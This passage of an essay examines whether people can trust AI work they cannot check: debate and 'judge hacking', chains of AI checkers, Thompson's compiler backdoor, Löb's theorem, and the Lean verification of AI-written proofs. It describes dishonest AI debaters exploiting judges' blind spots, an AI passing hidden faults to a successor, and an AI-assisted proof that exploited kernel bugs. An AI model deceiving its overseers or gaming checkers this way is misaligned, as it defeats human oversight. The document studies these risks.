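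Systematic errors are more dangerous because a debater can exploit them. Suppose a judge always misunderstands one kind of statistical inference that makes up one in 1,000 of the steps she might see. She would judge 99.9% of randomly chosen steps correctly, but a dishonest Alice could design her argument so that the false step was of this kind. A dishonest Bob could also attack a true argument at a correct step that the judge would wrongly reject.

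*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in 2026 that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The three researchers call this "judge hacking" and suggested that a jury of people with different backgrounds and beliefs might reduce the risk. But if most jurors share a bias, the majority will repeat the error, and adding more jurors like them will not help.

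In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving represents the human judge as a source of answers that may be systematically wrong, and requires the whole procedure to be safe anyway. This is stricter than requiring it to find out what the judge would say about every small question, since even a complete set of those answers could support a false conclusion.

One partial remedy is to restrict what debaters may rely on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs an AI judge to treat a mathematical solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proving it, because a debater might cite a theorem that does not exist. This rule blocks one way of fooling the judge, but it also means that some correct solutions are rejected.

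Rules of this kind are harder to write for "fuzzy tasks", which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes as tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A post with the same title adds that debate has no good way of combining pieces of evidence that are not independent. If 40 of the 66 studies that support a drug used the same patients, those 40 provide much weaker evidence than 40 separate studies would. Every study might be sound, which would leave Bob no false subclaim to dispute, but it would still be a mistake to count each one as independent evidence.

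Another response is to ask less of the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers change their minds instead of defending fixed answers. The advisers look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and the judge rules on it only if they still disagree. In the paper's mathematical model, a judge with no ability of her own can only guess between the two sides of a debate, so she does better if the advisers usually agree on the truth. But she also tends to accept a wrong answer if both advisers settle on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest and reason reliably, which a weak judge cannot establish from their agreement alone.

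## The view that trust must pass through a chain of AI systems

A debate between AI systems still ends with a question that a person can decide. According to the last of the five positions, AI systems will eventually produce so much work, and such difficult work, that people will be unable to decide even these small questions and will have to accept one system's verdict on another.

### Why people might have to trust AI checkers

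Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew by more than a million lines a day. Someone who reads one line a second for eight hours reads 28,800 lines, so keeping up would have taken about 41 people, even if they checked nothing.

Lean could check that proof, but most software has no such checker. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. This one could compile the Linux operating system, but nobody was formally verifying it.

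More human readers would help when there is too much reasoning to check, but not when the arguments are too difficult for any of them. A second AI system then has to do the checking, and some projects already work this way. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude models wrote programs that check the output of other software, along with proofs about those programs. A human set the aim and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

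The argument shows only that people must trust AI checkers if they want to use work they can't check themselves. A city council can reject a bus plan that its officials can't assess, but it gives up more by refusing as the plans get better.

### An induction from one system to the next

The hopeful version of this view resembles a proof by induction:

1. People have good reason to trust a first system, because they can check its work themselves.
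2. If people have good reason to trust one system, it can help them check a slightly stronger one, which gives them good reason to trust that one too.
3. By repeating the second step, people can come to have good reason to trust a system far beyond their own abilities.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* studies one such link. A weaker AI system that people trust questions a stronger system to find out whether a program meets its specification. The weaker system could not write the program itself.

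Each step assumes that a trustworthy system can tell whether a slightly stronger one is trustworthy. This is a different skill from doing the original task well. A system might translate contracts faultlessly but fail to notice a mistranslation that a stronger system had disguised. Hidden errors can also become more common even if every check works as intended. If each check allows the rate of hidden errors to rise by 1%, that rate can double in 70 steps.

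Checks also fail sometimes. If a chain has ten links, each 99% reliable, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 100 links, it is about 37%. For a ten-link chain to be 99% reliable, each link would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

The figure for ten links doesn't depend much on whether the links fail independently. If all the failures happened together, the whole chain would hold 99% of the time, and no pattern of failures could bring this below 90%. Independence matters much more when several systems check the same thing, because checkers that miss the same faults add little to one another, and different models often make the same mistakes.

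It is harder to know whether each link is 99% reliable. People can measure the first link's reliability by comparing its verdicts with their own. By the eighth link, they may have only the seventh system's verdicts to compare with. If the third system wrongly approves a fourth that hides faults, all the later approvals depend on that mistake.

People can reduce this risk by testing the far end of the chain directly. For example, they could ask the tenth system to draw up exam timetables, which a clerk can check. But good results on timetables might not carry over to tasks that nobody can check.

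### The regress problem

If one system checks another, someone can ask what checks the first. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Klein's *Infinitism* describes a person who gives a reason for a belief, then has to give a reason for that reason, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* distinguishes three answers by the shape of the chain of reasons each allows.

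Foundationalists think the chain can stop at something that needs no further support from the chain. For AI checkers, this would be a trusted base, the parts that people rely on without another part checking them. It might be a program short enough to read, or a question that a person can answer. People can still have reasons to rely on this base, such as having read and tested the program.

Coherentists allow reasons to support one another. In the same way, system A might check B, B check C, and C check A. Their agreement is evidence if their developers built them separately and they tend to make different mistakes, but it is not evidence if they would approve one another even when all were faulty. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair software and prove the repairs correct, uses a panel of models to audit the specifications. It treats their verdicts as "evidence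 rather than proof".

**An endless chain.** Infinitists accept a series of reasons that never ends or repeats. Nobody could run infinitely many checks, but an infinitist can say that another reason only needs to be available whenever someone asks for one. Similarly, a company might let customers appeal any AI verdict to another system.

An endless chain of checkers could fail if each approved a result on the assumption that the next would examine it properly. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about open problems in this area, describes a similar failure called the "procrastination paradox". An agent puts off achieving its goal because it trusts its future self to do so, and its future self does the same, so the goal is never reached. One commenter on the post therefore wants assurance that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent has verified it.

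DeMillo and Lipton argue that computer-checked mathematics has no secure foundation. To accept one of OpenAI's Lean-verified papers, they write, a mathematician must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean in use and the engineers who wrote its kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean in turn depends on another compiler and an operating system. They consider the proof a "dogmatic assertion" unless people can trace and verify every link in this chain.

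They add that a single mistake could spread, a danger they call the "Single Point of Collapse". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a false lemma in a shared library could let a program "prove" any statement.

Their list of things to trust is too long. Mathematicians do not need to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel should reject an invalid step wherever it came from. A bad translation matters mainly if it changes the statement or definitions, which people can inspect separately. The remaining things to trust are the kernel and the software and hardware that run it.

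Fukui recounts that people answered the objection to trusting computer proofs by replacing special-purpose programs with a general logical kernel, whose results they trusted by 2026. DeMillo and Lipton reply with cases from the same year in which Lean accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. These cases are good reason to keep testing the kernel, but they do not show that people must trace every link in the chain before they can justifiably believe a result, a standard that most human mathematics would also fail.

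### Thompson's hidden instructions

The worry about lower layers goes back to *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson (1984), who co-created the Unix operating system. Thompson showed that a compiler could contain a fault that nobody would find by reading its source code.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into an executable, the file of zeros and ones that the computer runs. Since a compiler is also a program, programmers use an existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson explained his attack in three stages:

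1. **A program can reproduce itself.** It can output a copy of its own source code, along with any extra material the programmer has included.
2. **A compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains.** Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for a character with the number 11. Programmers first write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and build the compiler. They can then replace the number with \v, because the executable already contains it. Later versions inherit the number, although it appears nowhere in their source code.
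3. **An attacker can hide malicious instructions in the same way.** One instruction makes the compiler add a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Another makes it insert both instructions whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes the instructions from its source code. Every later version built with it will still contain them.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He warned that similar faults would be even harder to find at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

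If one AI system in a chain helps to train the next, it could similarly pass on a fault that does not appear in any code or document people read.

### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a dissertation from 2009, uses a second compiler to detect Thompson's attack. Suppose a programmer suspects an executable, A, that is supposed to come from source code S. In the simplest case, A was built by using an earlier copy of itself to compile S. The programmer can then do the following:

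1. Compile S with an independently written compiler, T, to produce a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S again with X, to produce Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will usually look different, because T and A translate code differently. But if A matches its source code, X and A should behave the same, so Y, the program X produces from S, should be an exact copy of A. If A contains Thompson's hidden instructions and T does not, Y will lack them and won't match A.

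Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions, such as that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. He also demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. T does not have to be trustworthy in general, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack, or even write it herself.

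Passing the test shows only that the executable matches its source code. Someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it does anything harmful. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added data-reporting code to the programs it compiled. His test would not normally catch this. The method is also harder to apply to hardware, because it is difficult to tell whether two chips are identical.

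Wheeler's reply is useful for the software beneath a proof checker, but much less useful for a language model. Even if people could confirm which training program and data produced a model, they could not tell from reading them how the model would behave. They can compare the answers of two separately trained models, but matching answers may just mean that both models have the same fault.

### Löb's theorem

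In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules out another way to end the regress, in which a system proves that its own reasoning is trustworthy. The theorem applies to a large class of logical systems.

Suppose a system T proves statements by fixed rules and can reason about arithmetic, and therefore about its own proofs. To trust its own logic, T would need to accept that every statement it can prove is true. Löb showed that if T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" for a particular statement P, it can also prove P.

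The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then P is true." Logicians can construct such sentences using a method Kurt Gödel developed.

1. Suppose T can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L, because it can check the proof.
2. L and the fact that T can prove L together imply P. So T can prove P.
3. T can go through this reasoning itself, and so prove that *if* it can prove L, it can prove P.
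4. Now suppose T trusts its own proof of P, so that if it can prove P, then P is true. It follows that if T can prove L, P is true.
5. That is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T can prove P.

None of these steps uses any evidence about P. If T could prove that its proofs of every statement are right, it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always right.

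Despite the theorem, everything T proves may be true, and people may have good reasons to believe this, even though T cannot turn those reasons into a proof. But the theorem creates a difficulty for the hopeful induction. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an argument that an agent would ideally be able to make: a smarter successor uses reasoning similar to the agent's own, the agent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's reasoning is sound too. In formal logic, this argument leads to inconsistency.

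### Reasoning about smarter successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A takes only actions it has proved safe, and is considering building a faster agent, B, that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. A can prove that B will take only actions B has proved safe. But to conclude that those actions *are* safe, A would have to trust the logic it shares with B, and Löb's theorem prevents this.

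A could instead work out each of B's actions in advance, but if it could do that in every situation, B would be no smarter than A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A could also give B a weaker logic, which A's own logic may be able to prove consistent. Each successor would then need a weaker logic than the last, but the hopeful induction depends on the systems becoming stronger.

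Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed attempts to solve the problem in a technical report that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). They thought that real agents probably would not rely entirely on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor without predicting its every action.

*Vingean Reflection* describes two partial solutions. One allows an endless series of agents, each trusting the next, but leads to the procrastination paradox. The other avoids the paradox but lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals.

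The post also describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When the agent reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but under most of the designs it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. By contrast, Burge's mathematician is entitled to rely on her memory of a lemma. People could likewise be justified in trusting a system that cannot certify itself, but they would need some other ground.

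Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected value. In the paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance, and the same idea is applied to people's trust in AI. One early result requires the agent to assume that its own decisions are good, an assumption Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call "bold and unjustifiable". They try to replace it with more realistic assumptions, but think such theorems are still far from giving practical advice.

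The theorem also does not rule out checking proofs one at a time. A cannot certify in advance everything that B might prove, but if B writes out a proof that a particular action is safe, A can check each step. A chain in which each system checks individual results is therefore easier to justify than one in which each system certifies whatever the next will do.

### Where the chain could end

One candidate for the trusted base is a small checker whose code people can read. It would test every result the same way, whichever AI system produced it. People could also run other checkers on the same proofs and use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that built it. But the checker can only establish that a result meets its specification.

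The chain could also end at the specification, if a person approves it. Approving a specification takes far less reading than checking a proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi measured ten computer-checked results that OpenAI released in August 2026 and found that the proofs took up 379 times as much space as the statements people needed to read.

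Short statements can still be hard to judge. The files introduced 218 new definitions instead of relying on those that mathematicians had already vetted in Lean's library. One result was a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Its statement was only 223 lines long, but four weeks later people were still disputing whether the formal result meant what it was supposed to. Very few specialists in that field also read Lean fluently. OpenAI's records described the release as "agent-reviewed", and some people in the public discussion settled the question for themselves by asking language models, so the chain of trust again ended with AI systems.

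Physical measurement does not depend on another system's opinion. If a chain of AI systems approves a bridge design, engineers can load the finished bridge and measure how far it bends. In *Who verifies the verification systems?*, the blogger solresol expects access to physical reality to become scarce, along with people willing to sign their names to results that may be wrong. Measurements take time and money, and some come too late to inform a decision. A city has to choose its flood defences before it can see whether they work, which may take 50 years. Many instruments also contain software, which people still have to trust.

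The last candidate is an institution that can answer for the result. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program might matter more than trusting a statement that it contained no hidden instructions. DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies present their results at meetings of the American Mathematical Society. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance would not certify that a theorem was correct. But the company would have to send someone to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions, and the company's reputation would suffer if the result turned out to be wrong.

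Holding companies responsible for their results would give them a reason to check those results before announcing them. But no company representative could explain a proof that no human can follow. She could defend the formal statement and describe how the company had checked the proof, though this would probably not satisfy DeMillo and Lipton. She would also need to know that those checks were sound. If the company's experts had only an AI system's verdict to rely on, holding the company responsible would not give anyone an independent reason to believe the result.

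## Can a proof be trusted if no one can read it?

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, was in much the same position as that company representative when he announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the same four-page note, he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He chose not to publish a prose version he had drafted with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages, and released the proof only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months.

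The next day, the people who develop Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct, although nobody had read it by then. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement, and Alpöge felt he had to reject a cynical interpretation of the timing, but a company's motives don't affect whether a proof checker accepts a file.

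Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read this one. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added that several readers had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. They could find the problems because the proof was readable, but that had not kept Masullo from making them.

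Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained eight days earlier what people should ask before they believe a theorem because "it was checked in Lean". His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

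The certification of Alpöge's proof answers them in turn.

### Reading the statement

The Riemann hypothesis describes where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, can be 0. The function, written ζ(s), takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. Mathlib states the hypothesis in one line of code. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

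The first exception is needed because ζ is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so s = −2 would otherwise refute the statement. The second is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere. Mathlib's ζ happens to be about −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause guide to the statement, recounts that the first formal version left out this exception until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed it out. The omission turned out to be harmless, but if the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not Riemann was right.

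Loeffler and Stoll wrote this line and published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, and other experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Alpöge and Claude therefore did not choose the statement they had to prove. They did write three of the five theorem statements in the release. These three extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Even including these, a person has only about twenty lines to read.

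Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that also allows 0, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but a sound checker will never accept a proof of it.

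A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will then go through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target, his version required that subtracting the target from their sum give 0. Lean gives 0 whenever it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up only to 6. All six kernels he ran accepted the proof.

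One way to guard against this is to derive a familiar result from the formal statement. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been as empty as Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, it would not have yielded Robin's inequality.

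### Statements that take thousands of lines

Reading the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is a large job in itself. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math used dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages, and translating it turned up many typographical errors and dropped assumptions, as well as 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. There is therefore more reason to trust that the steps are correct in the unreadable version than in the one mathematicians had relied on for decades.

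But the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, because Mathlib does not yet contain most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that they were right was that Axiom had proved the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. The proof is therefore evidence against that kind of error, but it would not expose a definition so loose that it also covered groups it should exclude.

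People can also test a definition by proving known facts about what it defines. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves that each is simple, how many elements it has, and other properties that specialists would recognise. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups as Höhn's, readers would have much less reason to doubt Axiom's definitions of those 15.

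Other famous problems may be harder to state formally. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

OpenAI's October papers raise a simpler problem. DeMillo and Lipton objected to the attention these 722 manuscripts would consume, but readers also have to find out what the accompanying Lean code proves. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result, but it is not the conjecture. A reader who assumed from the Lean file that a computer had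 checked the proof of the conjecture would be mistaken.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run his tests systematically on many of the papers. He had no reason to expect failures, and the work only needed someone willing to do it.

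Even when the theorem is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without telling anyone. The theorem is then proved, but the check gives readers no reason to believe the written argument. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder for a computer than any problem at a fixed level of a standard scale of difficulty. This result concerns all possible texts and does not stop a number theorist from judging one line about ζ. Torres points out that Alpöge's proof avoids the mismatch because there was no written argument for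 the code to differ from.

### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

The second question is not trivial for a proof with millions of lines. When Lean compiles a file, it fills in the details that the code leaves implicit and sends the resulting proofs to the kernel. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

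Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error by the afternoon of the day Alpöge released them (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of other people had done the same by the time of the certification, and each of them obtained an identical exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every definition and every step. The export matters because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with the check, whereas the exported file contains nothing that runs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat it.

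The third question is whether the 17 million lines hide a trick. The code might redefine a term so that "Riemann hypothesis" means something easy, or assume what it is supposed to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the code's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An unproved step marked with Lean's placeholder, "sorry", would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

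### Could a bug have let the proof through?

A faulty kernel might accept an invalid proof, so checking with Lean's kernel alone cannot settle the last question. Several people had written other kernels, in different programming languages, that can check the same exported file. One, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine, and another, con-leche, took little more than three. Both accepted the proof, as did two other kernels. Lean's own kernel also accepted every file when Sutherland replayed them one at a time.

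The certification came slightly before the slowest test had finished. On the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, Lean's kernel was still checking the exported file as a single piece. Sutherland had also found that older copies of con-leche and its companion con-ron could not handle one construction in the proof, so they gave no verdict. Neither fact casts much doubt on the result, since no checker rejected the proof. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero".

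People took this question seriously because on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A valid disproof would have been major news, but Kumar's depended on a bug in Lean's kernel.

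Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by the language's creator (de Moura, 2026), and released a corrected version the same day. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem.

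The "disproof" had also passed nanoda, which people used to catch such faults. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but Kumar's week-old copy had an unrelated one, which its developers had already fixed. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which only a small, protected part of the program can create theorems, so nobody needs to store enormous proofs for rechecking. He does not claim that this design is immune to bugs, and mentions some in Isabelle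 too.

De Moura answers that fooling both checkers took two different bugs, one of which an update would have removed. Better evidence for his side soon followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel and found several, all of which Nanoda caught. These bugs show that a second kernel can reject what the first lets through. They aren't quite the case Paulson was asking for, because they were found in a deliberate search rather than through a false proof that someone had believed.

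The episode changed how people check Lean proofs. A public checking service started running nanoda by default, and the developers added tests for the exploit. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). There are formal proofs about two of these kernels, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision and proved that any collection of definitions and theorems the kernel accepts is free of contradiction, provided that a form of set theory is. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method has no programming mistakes of the kind seen in July.

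The proof about con-leche does not rule out every error. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program may have bugs, which is why Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language to make con-ron. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. The proof also has to assume that set theory is consistent, and Löb's theorem explains why some such assumption is unavoidable.

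Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is reassuring about Alpöge's proof, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a successful exploit might go unnoticed. The stronger reason for confidence is that a false proof would have had to get past all five kernels. Kumar's case shows that a false proof can get past two kernels when one is out of date. Getting past five, two of which are supported by proofs, would take a very unlikely combination of faults.

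### How reliable is Lean's logic?

A checker could follow its rules perfectly and still accept false theorems if the rules were inconsistent. Thomas Hales, whose referees could not finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture, discusses this in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

Mathematicians have faced inconsistent rules before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Ernst Zermelo responded with axioms for set theory that do not allow such a set to be formed. Russell responded with type theory, in which the set's definition is ungrammatical, like a sentence without a verb. Most mathematicians learned Zermelo's approach, but Lean uses a descendant of Russell's.

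Hales reassures readers who trust set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of Lean's general kind, and how to translate one version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. If Werner's type theory contained a contradiction, the strengthened set theory would contain one too. Believing in the type theory is therefore not much riskier than believing in set theory.

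Werner's paper covers a particular version of the logic, so it does not by itself settle the question for Lean. The proof about con-leche comes closer, because it concerns a program that checks actual Lean files. De Moura also stresses that the July bug was a mistake in the kernel's code, not a flaw in the logic. This matters for older results, because an inconsistency in the logic would undermine every proof. After a programming mistake, people can fix the program and rerun the old proofs, and nearly all of them should pass.

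The kernel's reliability matters more as formal proofs get larger. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture was 500,000 lines long and took about 20 years of human work, and the people writing it would probably have noticed if the computer had accepted something absurd. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long and took 11 days. When nobody watches a proof being written, the kernel has to catch mistakes that a human author might have caught.

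### What a person still has to understand

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) charts how it shrank. Volunteers had trimmed the original from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million. Anthropic's readable edition had about 478,000 lines, including comments, and a compact edition has only 76,000 lines of code. Rubinstein ran all six kernels available in Lean on the compact edition, and after five hours all of them had accepted it.

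The shorter proof is still far too long for most people to read, but it is much easier to check. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, and the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores. A sceptic therefore no longer has to rely on Sutherland's word for the result. De Toffoli and Duede value proofs because anyone can work through them alone. Being able to check the proof on a home computer restores a little of that independence, though the person running the check learns only that the proof passed.

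People are beginning to understand the argument only after its proof was checked, whereas understanding usually comes first. Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove, and Rubinstein lists what is still missing. These gaps do not weaken the reasons to believe the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the guide.

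Anyone who wants to accept the theorem without relying on such a guide must understand what it states and why a successful check is a good reason to believe it. According to the instructions that come with the shorter proof, readers should read the file of statements, the five theorems and the list of axioms, then run the check. Understanding why the check is good evidence requires some idea of what a kernel does, why different kernels are unlikely to fail on the same proof, and what happened in July. A person can learn this without knowing any of the number theory in the proof, and it will be equally useful for the next proof.

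Most people will take even these things on trust, and specialists do so in part. The twenty lines use words such as "riemannZeta", whose meaning depends on further definitions in Mathlib. The original proof and the shorter one were built on different versions of the library. Sutherland compared them and found that the top-level definitions matched but some of the underlying ones differed. He said that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors, so no one person has examined all of it. But each definition is short enough to read, and a doubter can follow the ones behind ζ as far down as she likes.

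## How far does cheap checking reach outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, few of the jobs people give to AI systems, such as research or planning bus routes, have a specification exact enough for a proof checker. Such work may still be easier to check than to do. People disagree about how often this is true, especially in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many alignment researchers hope to hand much of their own research over to AI systems, which would be reckless if nobody could tell good research from bad.

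### Is judging easier than doing?

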